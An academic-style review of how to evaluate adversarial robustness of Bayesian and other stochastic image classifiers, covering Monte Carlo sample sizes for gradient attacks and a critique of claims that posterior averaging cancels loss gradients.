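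In the second run, which uses a rival class, the attacker picks the wrong class c with the highest value in logp_mean, holds it fixed for that step, and uses logp_mean[c] − logp_mean[y] as the loss. If every sample is so confident that the computed gradient is zero, the attacker can instead use the logit margin z_c − z_y averaged over the samples. This loss doesn't match the deployed model exactly, but STILL_CORRECT still evaluates the result using the mean prediction.

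Drawing new weights at every step follows the original EOT procedure. Salman and colleagues instead kept the same noise samples through all steps of an attack when generating training examples. Reusing samples makes the loss easier to follow from step to step, but PGD can overfit to those draws, much as it did to the posterior-mean network. How many draws each step needs depends on how much the gradients vary between samples.

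## How many weight samples the attack needs

FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so sampling noise harms the attack at a pixel only if it flips the sign there. The number of weight samples the attacker needs therefore depends on how large the mean gradient is at each pixel compared with how much the gradient varies between samples.

### How noise flips a sign

Suppose a gradient entry has mean μ and standard deviation σ across weight draws. The average of S independent draws has the same mean and a standard deviation of σ/√S. If that average is roughly normal, as the central limit theorem suggests for large S, then

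$$P(\text{wrong sign}) \approx \Phi\left(-\sqrt{S}\,\frac{|\mu|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. *Dissecting Adam* (2017), which studies the noisy gradients that arise in training, gives an equivalent formula. If all entries are the same size, a step with a fraction p of wrong signs keeps 1 − 2p of its first-order gain. When every entry has a mean one tenth of its standard deviation, the figures are:

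| Attack samples | Wrong signs | First-order gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 8% |
| 10 | 38% | 25% |
| 100 | 16% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 0.08% | 99.8% |

Reducing the share of wrong signs to below 5% takes about 270 draws at this ratio of σ to |μ|, and reducing it to below 1% takes about 540. The number of draws grows with the square of σ/|μ|, so halving the mean gradient quadruples the number needed. If the mean is exactly zero, taking more draws does not help.

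When noise dominates, the expected gain at a pixel is roughly proportional to √S μ²/σ, so ten times as many weight samples bring only about three times the gain. *Enhancing SignSGD* (2026) finds the same pattern in training by sign steps. Its measure of progress is linear in the gradient where the signal is strong and quadratic where noise dominates.

In a real image the ratio varies from pixel to pixel, which usually helps the attacker. Suppose a tenth of the pixels have a ratio of 1 and the rest a ratio of 0.1, with the same σ everywhere. Ten draws give the wrong sign at 34% of pixels, but the step keeps 64% of its gain because nearly all the errors fall on pixels with small gradients.

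The calculation assumes independent draws, a normal average, a loss that is close to linear over the step, and pixels that don't hit the edge of their valid range. Successive HMC samples are often correlated, so a hundred of them may be equivalent to far fewer independent ones. Errors at different pixels are also correlated, because a single weight draw changes the whole gradient. This correlation doesn't change the expected gain, but it makes the result for any one image vary more between attacks.

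The normal approximation is very inaccurate for skewed gradients when S is small. Take the pixel from the earlier example, whose gradient is +5 for a quarter of the draws and −1 for the rest. The formula gives a 42% chance of a wrong sign from one draw, but the true chance is 75%. It falls to 24% with ten draws and about 2% with a hundred. *Stochastic Sign Descent Methods* (2019) explicitly assumes that the right sign is more likely than the wrong one, and gives a counterexample in which sign-based training fails without this assumption.

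*signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant* (2018) gives an upper bound on the probability of a wrong gradient sign that holds for any symmetric noise with a single peak, even if it isn't normal. With a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.1 for a single draw, the bound is 21% for 100 draws and 2.2% for 1,000.

The finite-sample bias in the gradient of the loss of the average does not change the signs FGSM uses, so the formula needs no correction for it. To apply the formula to that loss, one should compute μ and σ from the gradients of the true class's *probability*, because those are the terms the attack sums.

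### The angle between attack and prediction

Däubener and Fischer approach the problem geometrically. In their main analysis, they limit the Euclidean (ℓ2) length of the perturbation instead of the change in each pixel, so the attack moves along the gradient rather than its sign.

Let m_c be the lead of the true class over a wrong class c, averaged over the prediction samples. Let v_c be the direction in which that lead shrinks fastest, with a length equal to the rate at which it shrinks. If the classifier's outputs are linear in the input, a perturbation δ changes the lead to

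$$m_c - \|v_c\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2 \cos\alpha_c ,$$

where α_c is the angle between v_c and δ. At 90 degrees or more, the perturbation can never make class c win, however long it is. At a smaller angle, class c fails to overtake the true class as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{m_c}{\|v_c\|_2 \cos\alpha_c}.$$

The classifier withstands the attack if and only if each wrong class meets one of these conditions. The theorem also requires both the attack samples and the prediction samples to classify the original input correctly. With a lead of 0.6 and a gradient of length 1, a perturbation aligned with the gradient succeeds at length 0.6, while one 60 degrees off has to be twice as long.

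A second condition, for curved classifiers, follows from a limit on how fast the gradient can change. It is sufficient but not necessary. Both conditions were tested on 100 Fashion-MNIST images, using a BNN smoothed with input noise. The linear condition tracked the actual accuracy well for small perturbations. The second was so strict that it held for almost no images as the perturbations grew.

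Attack samples matter because they determine how noisy the direction of δ is. Däubener and Fischer conjectured that the expected angle rises with the variance of the gradient and falls with the length of its mean, and simulations with pairs of 1,000-dimensional Gaussian vectors agreed. They gave no closed form, but a simple approximation works when the noise is spread over many coordinates. Let ρ be the total variance of the gradient from one draw divided by the squared length of the mean gradient. With S_A attack samples and S_P prediction samples,

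$$\cos\alpha \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+\rho/S_A)(1+\rho/S_P)}} .$$

The noise in the two directions is independent, so it mostly cancels in their inner product, but it adds to the length of each. If every entry has the ratio of 0.1 used above, ρ is 100. The table gives gradient lengths as multiples of the mean gradient's length.

| Attack samples | Prediction samples | Cosine | Length of prediction gradient | Product |
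|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 10.0 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.07 | 10.0 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.10 | 10.0 | 1.00 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The product in the last column determines how much the attack reduces the lead, and it depends only on the attack samples. Adding prediction samples improves the alignment but shortens the gradient by the same factor, so the product stays the same. Däubener and Fischer prove that this holds in general. Because the two sets of draws are independent, the expected product equals the inner product of the *mean* gradient and the average attack direction, which does not depend on the number of prediction samples.

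Their argument concerns an expected value, but the outcome for a single image can still depend on the number of prediction samples. Suppose an attack leaves half the images with a mean lead of +0.1 and the other half with −0.1, and the lead varies between weight samples with a standard deviation of 0.2. A single prediction sample classifies 69% of the first group correctly and 31% of the second. The mean over 100 samples classifies almost all of the first group correctly and almost none of the second. Overall accuracy is 50% in both cases. Adding prediction samples leaves accuracy unchanged only if about as many images lie just on the wrong side of the decision boundary as just on the right side.

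### What the experiments found

Däubener and Fischer tested this on six networks. Four were small networks for Fashion-MNIST: a BNN trained by variational inference, an "infinite mixture" that also has random weights but maximises the likelihood of its averaged prediction, and two networks that add Gaussian noise to the input. The other two were large networks for CIFAR-10 that used Monte Carlo dropout with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6. The main attack was a single ℓ2 gradient step using 1 to 1,000 attack samples, and the networks used 100 prediction samples.

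Using more weight samples made the attack stronger on all six networks, but by very different amounts. The BNN's accuracy kept falling up to 100 samples but hardly fell between 100 and 1,000. For the dropout network with the lower probability, five samples worked about as well as 100. The infinite mixture has a much noisier gradient than the BNN and was harder to attack.

Their measurements for the two random-weight networks on Fashion-MNIST also allow a rough estimate of how many samples the attack needs. The BNN's mean gradient had a length of 0.52, or about 0.019 per pixel over 784 pixels, and the average standard deviation of an entry was 0.032, so the ratio of mean to standard deviation is about 0.59. For the infinite mixture the ratio is about 0.19, since the mean gradient was nearly as long but the standard deviation was 0.096. By the sign formula, a ten-sample FGSM step would keep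 about 94% of its gain on the BNN and 45% on the infinite mixture, which would need about 100 samples to reach 94%. This estimate treats all pixels and images as alike, so it is only an order-of-magnitude guide, but it suggests that a sample size chosen for one network can be ten times too small for another with the same architecture.

The infinite mixture appeared robust partly because of noise and partly because some of its predictions were so confident that the gradient vanished. With 100 attack samples, switching from cross-entropy to a margin on the averaged logits strengthened the attack on the infinite mixture but not on the BNN.

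They then fixed the number of attack samples at 100 and varied the prediction samples, with these results for accuracy under attack:

| Network | 1 prediction sample | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNN | 35.8% | 36.3% | 36.5% |
| Infinite mixture | 44.7% | 47.2% | 48.0% |
| Input noise, variance 0.05 | 36.2% | 36.1% | 35.9% |
| Input noise, variance 0.1 | 40.6% | 39.9% | 39.7% |
| Dropout 0.3 | 42.6% | 42.7% | 42.8% |
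| Dropout 0.6 | 47.2% | 47.0% | 47.0% |

Increasing the number of prediction samples from 1 to 100 changed accuracy under attack by less than a percentage point for five of the six networks. The infinite mixture gained 3.3 points, but its accuracy on clean images also rose, from 79.2% to 85.7%, so its accuracy under attack stayed at about 56% of its clean accuracy.

Their supplementary tests include true FGSM, which limits the change to each pixel, on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset. More attack samples again lowered every network's accuracy, and the networks with more variable predictions again kept more of their accuracy. The tests also include an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network with random last-layer weights from a Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around the trained weights. Under a per-pixel limit, this network's accuracy fell from 48.0% with one attack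 sample to 45.0% with five and 43.9% with ten, while the mean cosine rose from 0.20 to 0.27.

The cosine between a sign step and the gradient depends on more than sampling noise, because a sign step doesn't point along the gradient even when the gradient is exact. If the gradient's entries follow a bell curve, the cosine is at most about 0.80, and it is lower if a few pixels dominate.

### Does any protection survive unlimited attack samples?

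Däubener and Fischer argue that taking more samples lets an attacker reduce the advantage of randomness but not remove it, because the prediction draws are still random and the expected angle stays above zero. They are right about the angle, since the cosine in the table above is only 0.10 when a perfectly informed attacker faces a single prediction draw.

The real attacker is at a large disadvantage compared with one who knows that draw in advance, but the angle is a poor measure of protection because the gradient of a single draw is also ten times as long as the mean gradient. With unlimited attack samples, δ points along the mean gradient, and for a linear classifier with two classes, no other perturbation of the same length lowers the expected lead further. If the remaining angle gave protection, the networks should have been most robust with one prediction sample, where the angle is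 largest. Only the network with the stronger input noise showed any sign of this, and the difference was about one point, little more than the variation between repeated runs.

When prediction also averages many draws, the remaining angle goes to zero. *Stochastic Security* (2020), which tests a defence that randomly transforms each image before classifying it, notes that the expected classifier is deterministic although each pass is random, and argues that evaluations should target the expected classifier. Earlier evaluations had typically used one draw or about 10 to 30, but the predicted labels of many images still changed from one prediction to the next. That defence needed about 150 draws for stable enough predictions.

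Any robustness that remains after averaging is ordinary robustness, which depends on how large the mean lead is and how fast it shrinks. Averaging may increase this robustness if the harmful directions differ between weight draws, because the mean gradient is then shorter than the individual ones. A short mean gradient also requires more attack samples, so an evaluator who uses too few will overestimate the increase, although part of it may be real.

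A system that predicts from a single draw keeps some protection. In the example with a mean lead of −0.1, it still classifies the image correctly 31% of the time. But the same randomness makes it misclassify images on the safe side of the boundary, and an attacker who can submit the image repeatedly gets another chance with each draw. The chance that the system is right five times in a row is about 0.3%.

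Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, studied single-draw systems of this kind. Their defence adds noise to an image, then cleans it with a diffusion model (a generator trained to remove noise) before classification. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, accuracy was 71.9% under PGD with fresh randomness, 59.3% when PGD averaged over draws, and 23.7% when the attack and the test used the same random seed. They attribute the difference to gradient masking and describe the averaged attack as a transfer attack, since it targets the average system but has to fool one particular draw.

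The 23.7% accuracy is against an attacker who knows the draw, but under the usual white-box threat model the attacker doesn't know fresh randomness in advance. The result shows that each cleaned-up version of the classifier is easy to break separately. A real attacker needs a single perturbation that works for most draws, and this experiment cannot show whether one exists within the radius.

They may be hard to find, judging by the directions Liu and Wei measured. Attacks computed for two different seeds had a mean cosine of only 0.08, and averaging raised the cosine with the known-seed attack to 0.17. Liu and Wei expect many more samples to raise it further and lower accuracy, but they have no measurements at cosines between about 0.2 and 1. If these perturbations behaved like the noisy gradients in the approximation above, even perfect averaging would raise the cosine only to √0.08, or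 about 0.28. This limit is rough because the perturbations come from many steps on a curved loss.

For BNNs with averaged predictions, the evidence is less favourable to the defender. Feng and colleagues used ten posterior samples per attack step and 100 for prediction. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, 40-step PGD reduced the accuracy of an HMC-trained network to 0.6%, while FGSM reduced it to 21.4%. A deterministic network with the same architecture, whose gradient has no sampling noise, kept 37.2% accuracy under FGSM, so sampling noise is not needed to explain why the single-step attack failed on so many images.

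### Fixed and fresh draws in many-step attacks

An attack that takes many steps with the same weight samples may overfit to them. An evaluator can measure this by comparing the attack's success on those samples with its success on new ones.

When PGD draws new weights at each step, errors at different steps partly cancel. Suppose the mean gradient at a pixel keeps the same sign throughout and its ratio to the standard deviation is 0.1. If PGD takes steps of ε/10 with one weight draw each, the pixel follows a random walk, clipped at ±ε, that is slightly more likely to step in the right direction. After several hundred steps, its average displacement in the right direction is about 0.5ε, compared with 0.08ε for FGSM with one draw. With ten draws per step, the averages are about 0.85ε for PGD and 0.25ε for FGSM.

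PGD therefore needs fewer draws per step, but not necessarily fewer in total. In this example the gradient never changes, so one FGSM step with 1,000 draws would do better than either PGD attack. In a deep network the gradient does change, so PGD usually does better.

Däubener and Fischer ran 100-step PGD with new draws at each step, so even the version with one sample per step used 100 different networks. They note that a few samples per step may therefore be enough, but accuracy fell further when they used more.

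The total number of gradient computations is the number of steps times the number of draws per step. The PGD attack by Feng and colleagues took 400 gradient computations per image, and they found no need for more than ten draws per step. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes an attack that used much more computation against a defence that randomly masks its input. The attack averaged 40 approximate gradients at each of 200 steps, or 8,000 per image.

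Recent studies differ on how soon extra draws stop improving the attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares 1, 5 and 10 draws per step in an attack that transfers between defences. Increasing the number from one to five helped substantially, but increasing it to ten added little and took much longer, because memory limits prevented the extra draws from running in parallel.

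*DRIFT* (2025) reports that robust accuracy levelled off more slowly for a stochastic defence under PGD with 5, 10 and 20 draws per step. Doubling from 10 to 20 draws lowered robust accuracy by only 1.1 points at a radius of 1/255 but by 6.3 points at 8/255, where the total fall from 5 to 20 draws was about 19 points. A sample size that is large enough at a small radius can therefore be too small at a larger one, and even 20 draws may have been too few at 8/255.

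An attacker can also use few draws in the early steps of the attack and more near the end. Arce and colleagues list such adaptive schedules among the ways to reduce the computation their Bayesian attacks need. The average number of draws their multilevel estimator uses depends on how quickly the probability falls from one level to the next. If each level is 2^1.5 times less likely than the one before, the average is about 2.2 times the smallest sample size. Making high levels rarer reduces this average but increases the variance.

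### When to stop adding samples

The simplest stopping rule is to double S until robust accuracy stops falling, but seeing no drop after one doubling can be misleading. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) found very similar results with 5 and 10 attack samples and used 5, because 10 took very long in its most compute-intensive setting. If the typical gradient entry has a ratio of 0.1, that doubling raises the first-order gain of a single step only from 18% to 25%, so accuracy might barely change even though the attack is still far from its full strength.

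A direct check on the noise requires two gradients for the same image, each from its own S draws. Let a be the share of pixels where their signs agree. If every entry has the same chance p of a wrong sign, then

$$2a - 1 = (1-2p)^2 ,$$

so the share of the first-order gain that the step keeps is about √(2a − 1). Agreement of 53% means the step keeps only about a quarter of its gain, and agreement of 73% means it keeps about two thirds. Entries differ in practice, so this is a rough guide, but it will expose a sample size that is much too small even when the accuracy curve is flat.

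A full procedure for one network and one radius could run as follows.

1. Choose the number of prediction samples P first. Attack some images, classify them with two independent sets of P draws, and raise P until the two sets almost always give the same label. If the deployed system uses fewer draws, report its accuracy at that number as well.
2. Start with about ten attack samples and attack at least 1,000 images. Classify the results with draws that the attack has not used.
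3. Double S and attack the same images again, with the same radius, loss, number of steps and step size. Record the accuracy and the sign agreement.
4. Repeat the whole attack at each S with several independent seeds, and report the mean and the spread between seeds.
5. Stop when two doublings in a row lower accuracy by no more than the spread and the sign agreement is well above 50%.
6. Repeat the search at each radius, since a larger one may need more samples.

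Using the same images for every value of S makes small changes in accuracy easier to detect. Suppose that after S is doubled, the network misclassifies 30 of 1,000 images that it classified correctly before, and correctly classifies 10 that it got wrong. Accuracy falls by 2 points with a standard error of about 0.6, so the fall is probably real. With two separate sets of 1,000 images and an accuracy near 40%, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, too large to reliably detect a 2-point fall.

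An evaluator who keeps the worst result for each image over several seeds should classify that image again with new prediction samples. Otherwise, the evaluator will count unlucky draws as successful attacks. If the system misclassifies an image 5% of the time, the image has only a 36% chance of being classified correctly in all 20 tests, even if the attacks have no effect.

If accuracy keeps falling until the compute budget runs out, the last measured accuracy is still a valid upper bound on robust accuracy. The report should give the whole curve, with the number of weight samples per step and the number of steps, so that readers can see the attack had not converged.

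## When averaging over the posterior cancels the gradient

Extra weight samples don't help the attacker if the mean gradient is zero. Carbone and colleagues stated a theorem that, in an idealised limit, the loss gradient of a BNN averages to zero over the posterior at almost every input that the data can produce. They concluded that gradient-based attacks fail in this limit, and they expected real BNNs to keep much of the protection.

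### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns the data manifold, which is the set of inputs that the data distribution can produce. Images of handwritten digits occupy a thin surface in the 784-dimensional space of pixel values, since most points in that space look like static. From an image on this surface, an attacker can move along the surface, towards other plausible digits, or off it. Directions perpendicular to the surface are called normal directions. For almost every x on the manifold, the theorem gives

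$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim p(w \mid D)}\big[\nabla_x L(x, w)\big] = 0 .$$

The result assumes unlimited training data and a manifold that is smooth almost everywhere. The network must be overparametrised, meaning wide enough to represent any function needed for the argument. Training must have converged completely, so that every posterior sample has zero loss on the whole manifold. The samples then agree on the manifold and can differ only off it. The prior must be uninformative (uniform, or a very wide bell curve), and the weights must come from the true posterior.

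The proof has four steps:

1. Every posterior sample has zero loss everywhere on the manifold, so moving along the manifold does not change the loss. Any gradient that remains must point off the manifold.
2. Take a sample whose normal gradient at x is v. The data do not constrain the network off the manifold, so one can add to its output a function that is zero on the manifold but slopes away from it, chosen to turn v into −v. A wide enough network can represent the result with some other setting of the weights.
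3. The two networks make the same predictions on all the data, so they have the same likelihood. With an uninformative prior, they also get the same posterior weight.
4. Their gradients, v and −v, cancel. Pairing every sample in this way leaves a mean of zero.

The first step also implies that, in this limit, gradient attacks on ordinary networks can only work where the data manifold has fewer dimensions than the input space. If the data filled a small ball around x, no small perturbation of x would leave the manifold, and the gradient would be zero throughout the ball. A lower-dimensional manifold makes a network potentially vulnerable, but it does not guarantee that an attack exists.

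All the samples give the true class the same probability at x, so the average loss and the loss of the average prediction have the same gradient there. If the samples' gradients cancelled exactly, an FGSM attack on either loss would fail.

The third step has a gap. Two weight settings can have the same posterior *density*, but the gradients cancel only if networks with gradient v and networks with gradient −v have the same total *probability*. Many weight settings can produce nearly the same function, and the 2020 proof does not show that the two groups are equally probable. Suppose networks with gradient v have 60% of the posterior probability and networks with gradient −v have 40%. The mean gradient is then 0.2v, and FGSM takes the same step as if every network had gradient v.

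Stating the argument in terms of the loss causes another difficulty. A smooth, non-negative loss is at its minimum wherever it equals zero, so each network's loss gradient is already zero there and averaging has nothing to cancel. The argument makes more sense for the network's output, which can slope in any direction off the manifold, or for a loss that is small but positive. A very confident network has a tiny cross-entropy gradient even without averaging, so a vanishing loss gradient is weak evidence that the gradients of the posterior samples are cancelling each other.

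Carbone and colleagues predicted that averaging over a bootstrap ensemble, which trains each network on a different resampling of the data, would give no protection because the networks vary along the manifold instead of perpendicular to it.

### What Gaussian processes add

In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) extend the 2020 paper. They describe the cancellation in that paper as a conjecture and acknowledge that it requires opposite gradients to be equally probable, which will not hold for an arbitrary distribution over weights. They then use Gaussian processes to prove the cancellation in a special case.

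A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, in which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. Its covariance function, or kernel, K(x, x′) sets how strongly the values at two inputs depend on each other. A BNN with independent normal priors on its weights approaches a Gaussian process as its layers become infinitely wide. In regression, the posterior mean of a Gaussian process has an exact formula:

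$$m(x) = \sum_i a_i\, K(x, x_i),$$

where the x_i are the training inputs and the coefficients a_i do not depend on x.

Bortolussi and colleagues assume that the manifold is a linear subspace, meaning a flat surface through the origin. For example, if one pixel has the value zero in every possible image, the data lie in a subspace and that pixel's direction is normal to it. Let v be any normal direction, so that v · x = 0 for every x in the subspace. If the kernel depends on the dot product, K(x, x′) = g(x · x′), the slope of the mean along v is

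$$\sum_i a_i\, g'(x \cdot x_i)\,(v \cdot x_i) = 0,$$

because every term contains v · x_i. The kernel of a wide, fully connected BNN also depends on x · x, but the slope of that term is 2v · x, which is zero as well.

The same result follows from symmetry. Reflecting the input space through the subspace changes neither the training points nor the kernel, so the posterior is the same at a point a distance h from the subspace and at its mirror image. The posterior mean is therefore a symmetric function of h, and because it is smooth, its slope is zero at h = 0. Symmetry does not determine how fast the mean falls on either side.

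The new proof works for a training set of any size, whereas the 2020 argument required unlimited data. With a finite dataset, a gradient can remain along the subspace, and an attacker can still follow it. This gradient disappears only when the loss is small everywhere on the subspace. A second theorem shows that, in two-class classification, the mean of the underlying function has no slope perpendicular to the subspace.

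The proof requires infinite width and a flat manifold. On a curved manifold, no single direction is perpendicular to all the training points, so the terms need not vanish. Bortolussi and colleagues expect approximate cancellation there because, for many kernels, only nearby training points have much influence. They also stress that the result applies only to the mean gradient. Individual networks sampled from the posterior generally still have nonzero gradients normal to the manifold, and the variance of those gradients is not zero.

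### Adversarial examples next to a zero gradient

Even exact cancellation only describes the gradient at one point. Suppose a posterior consists of two equally likely networks for a two-class problem, and let u be the signed distance from the manifold along one normal direction. The logit of the true class is 2 + u for network A and 2 − u − u² for network B, and the logistic function converts each logit to a probability. The attacker may choose any u from −3 to 3.

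| u | Network A | Network B | Mean probability of true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| −0.1 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| −2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −3 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

At u = 0 the two logits have slopes of +1 and −1, and both networks give the true class the same probability, so the mean gradient is exactly zero. FGSM therefore leaves u at 0, and so does PGD without a random start, however many steps it takes. Yet at u = −3 both networks misclassify the input, and the mean probability of the true class is 0.14.

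Starting at u = −0.1 is enough to recover the direction. Network B's slope there is −0.8, which no longer cancels network A's, and the mean probability rises with u at a rate of about 0.017. The attacker therefore lowers u, and the gradient keeps its sign all the way to −3. If the attack starts at +0.1, the attacker raises u instead, and the mean probability never falls below 0.49. That is just low enough for a misclassification but a much weaker result, so it is worth trying several random starts.

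An attacker who estimates the gradient from a few posterior samples may not need a random start. With ten draws from these two networks, the chance of getting exactly five of each is about 25%. Any other split leaves a nonzero gradient at u = 0, so FGSM moves the full distance in one direction or the other. With ε = 3, both endpoints fool the averaged model. Carbone and colleagues note more generally that FGSM can still work if the gradient's entries become tiny but keep a meaningful sign. In an image with hundreds of pixels, the attacker needs enough of those signs to be right, so a gradient left over from sampling noise is less reliable than in this one-dimensional example.

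The same thing can happen in the Gaussian-process limit. Take an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through) and no biases. Train it without noise on two points in the plane, with a target of 1 at (1, 0) and −3 at (−1, 0). Its posterior mean at the point (1, h) is

$$m(h) = 1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\,(h - \arctan h).$$

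The slope at h = 0 is zero, as the 2022 result requires, but the prediction changes sign at h ≈ 2.8 and reaches about −1.3 at h = 5.

Other kernels give real protection in this direction. With a squared-exponential kernel of length scale 1, moving a distance h off the subspace multiplies the posterior mean by exp(−h²/2), so the mean shrinks towards zero but never changes sign. Whether cancellation comes with robustness therefore depends on how the function behaves away from the manifold, which the gradient on the manifold does not show.

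### How small the averaged gradients become

Carbone and colleagues first looked for the effect on half moons, a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents whose exact distribution they knew. They used HMC to train networks with layers of 32 to 512 units on 5,000 to 15,000 points. The averaged gradients at 100 test points shrank as the networks and the training sets grew.

They then computed averaged gradients for 1,000 test images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which gave 784,000 gradient components per dataset. Gradients from single posterior samples were well away from zero. The components shrank as they averaged more samples and settled around zero by about 100 samples. They shrank faster for networks trained with HMC than for networks trained with variational inference, which is consistent with the theorem's requirement of a true posterior.

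Some of this shrinkage would happen under almost any posterior, because averaging reduces sampling noise whether the true mean gradient is zero or just small. The sign-agreement check described earlier can distinguish the two cases, because if the true mean is zero, agreement stays near 50% however many samples go into each average.

Bortolussi and colleagues ran a cleaner test on a regression problem in the plane, with all the data on the line x₁ = x₂. Because they knew this line, they could separate the part of the gradient normal to it from the part along it. The table gives their averages over 70 points for networks with one hidden layer. The HMC rows use a noise setting of 0.4, and the others come from standard training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

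| Training | Hidden units | Normal gradient | Gradient along the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 16 | 0.056 | 1.20 |
| HMC | 64 | 0.061 | 1.20 |
| HMC | 512 | 0.013 | 1.20 |
| SGD | 16 | 0.434 | 1.55 |
| SGD | 64 | 0.261 | 1.54 |
| SGD | 512 | 0.123 | 1.53 |

The averaged BNN has a much smaller normal gradient than the single network at every width. The normal gradient shrinks with width in both, although the HMC average rises slightly between 16 and 64 units. The normal gradient also depends strongly on the noise setting, which is the standard deviation the model assumes for errors in the data. Lowering this setting from 0.4 to 0.1 raises the widest BNN's normal gradient from 0.013 to 0.048, because a smaller value narrows the posterior and leaves less variation to average over.

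This is good evidence that averaging reduces normal gradients when the manifold is a straight line, but it applies only to points on the line. In the Gaussian-process limit of the same problem, the normal gradient is exactly zero on the line but not away from it, so an attacker who starts a small distance off the line has a gradient to follow.

### The attack results of 2020

Carbone and colleagues tested whether vanishing gradients stop an attack by comparing FGSM and PGD with random noise that added or subtracted ε at each pixel. They attacked 500 images per network with ε = 0.1 and computed each gradient from 250 posterior samples. PGD took 15 steps. The table shows accuracy under each attack, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

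| Dataset and inference method | Random signs | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, variational | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

Random noise does more damage than FGSM in three of the four rows. PGD is also weaker than FGSM in three rows, which is surprising because PGD can correct its direction at every step. The difference between PGD and FGSM is only one image in 500 on MNIST with variational inference, but it is 41 images on Fashion-MNIST.

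Carbone and colleagues took the success of random noise as confirmation of the theory. They concluded that FGSM and PGD had become ineffective because the gradients had vanished. Alternatively, the computed gradients may have carried no information about where the network was vulnerable. In that case, the table shows that the attack failed but reveals little about the network. The two explanations differ on why the gradients were of little use and on whether the network is any safer.

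The random-noise column is evidence against robustness. On MNIST with HMC, adding one random pattern per image reduced accuracy to 85.0%, so robust accuracy at this radius cannot be higher than that on these images. FGSM and PGD failed on many images that the network misclassified under random noise. This is gradient masking, whatever its cause, which is why evaluators often use random noise as a basic check on an attack.

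Cancellation also explains the figures poorly. The average of 250 sampled gradients is almost never exactly zero, even if the true mean is. FGSM would therefore still move nearly every pixel by the full ε, following the signs of the leftover noise. This should do at least roughly as much damage as random signs, which would put accuracy near 85%. The actual 96.0% is about what we would expect with no attack, since a similar HMC network in the same paper classified about 95% of clean MNIST images correctly.

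The simplest explanation is that many gradient entries were exactly zero, so FGSM left those pixels alone. Exact zeros usually mean that the computer's arithmetic has run out of precision. Another possibility is that the signs were wrong in a consistent way. Feng and colleagues do not dispute the theory in the infinite limit, but they traced the result to coding faults. After correcting the faults, they reduced the HMC network's accuracy on MNIST to 2.2% with PGD at a radius of 0.3.

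Carbone and colleagues also trained more than 1,000 networks with different settings and measured how far FGSM shifted the predicted probabilities. With HMC, the more accurate networks shifted less. Networks trained by SGD showed the opposite pattern, as did those trained by variational inference to some extent. The theorem would predict the HMC trend, but the trend would also appear if the more accurate networks were more confident and therefore had weaker loss gradients. The attack radius also differed between the three training methods, so their robustness can't be compared directly from the plots.

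The 2020 paper acknowledges several of these limitations. It says that no real network reaches the limit in the theorem, that there is no rigorous way to tell how close a given network is to it, and that its experiments covered only two attacks.

### The later attacks and the journal version

Bortolussi and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2022 with 50 posterior samples per gradient. They added the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation that changes the predicted class, and a network trained by SGD. They used a radius of 0.1 on MNIST and 0.05 on Fashion-MNIST.

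| Dataset and training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SGD | 98.4% | 37.6% | 33.4% | 35.8% |
| MNIST, variational | 97.4% | 62.3% | 50.8% | 51.2% |
| MNIST, HMC | 91.4% | 87.6% | 86.4% | 85.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, SGD | 89.1% | 51.0% | 41.0% | 43.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational | 86.2% | 62.2% | 58.1% | 58.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 82.8% | 66.1% | 63.9% | 65.0% |

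PGD is now stronger than FGSM in every row, as it should be. The apparent protection is also smaller than in 2020. For variational inference on MNIST, accuracy under FGSM at the same radius fell from 93.6% in the earlier table to 62.3% here, although the training settings may account for some of the change. The HMC network still appears far more robust than the SGD one, but its clean accuracy on MNIST is seven points lower. The table has no column for random noise, so readers cannot repeat the comparison that made the earlier results look suspicious.

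Bortolussi and colleagues point out that PGD improves little on FGSM for BNNs. This is true for the HMC networks, where the difference is one or two points, but on MNIST with variational inference, PGD lowers accuracy by a further 11.5 points, nearly three times the difference for the SGD network. All these attacks on BNNs also use averaged loss gradients, so they share any fault in how the code computes them.

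To avoid computing gradients directly, they tried ZOO, an attack that queries the model at nearby inputs and estimates the slope from the differences. It was least effective on HMC networks and most effective on SGD networks, with variational inference in between. This result rules out some faults in the gradient code, but ZOO still estimates a local slope, which in the two-network example would also be almost zero at u = 0. If the model's probabilities have rounded to exactly 1, nearby queries all return the same value and ZOO's estimate is exactly zero.

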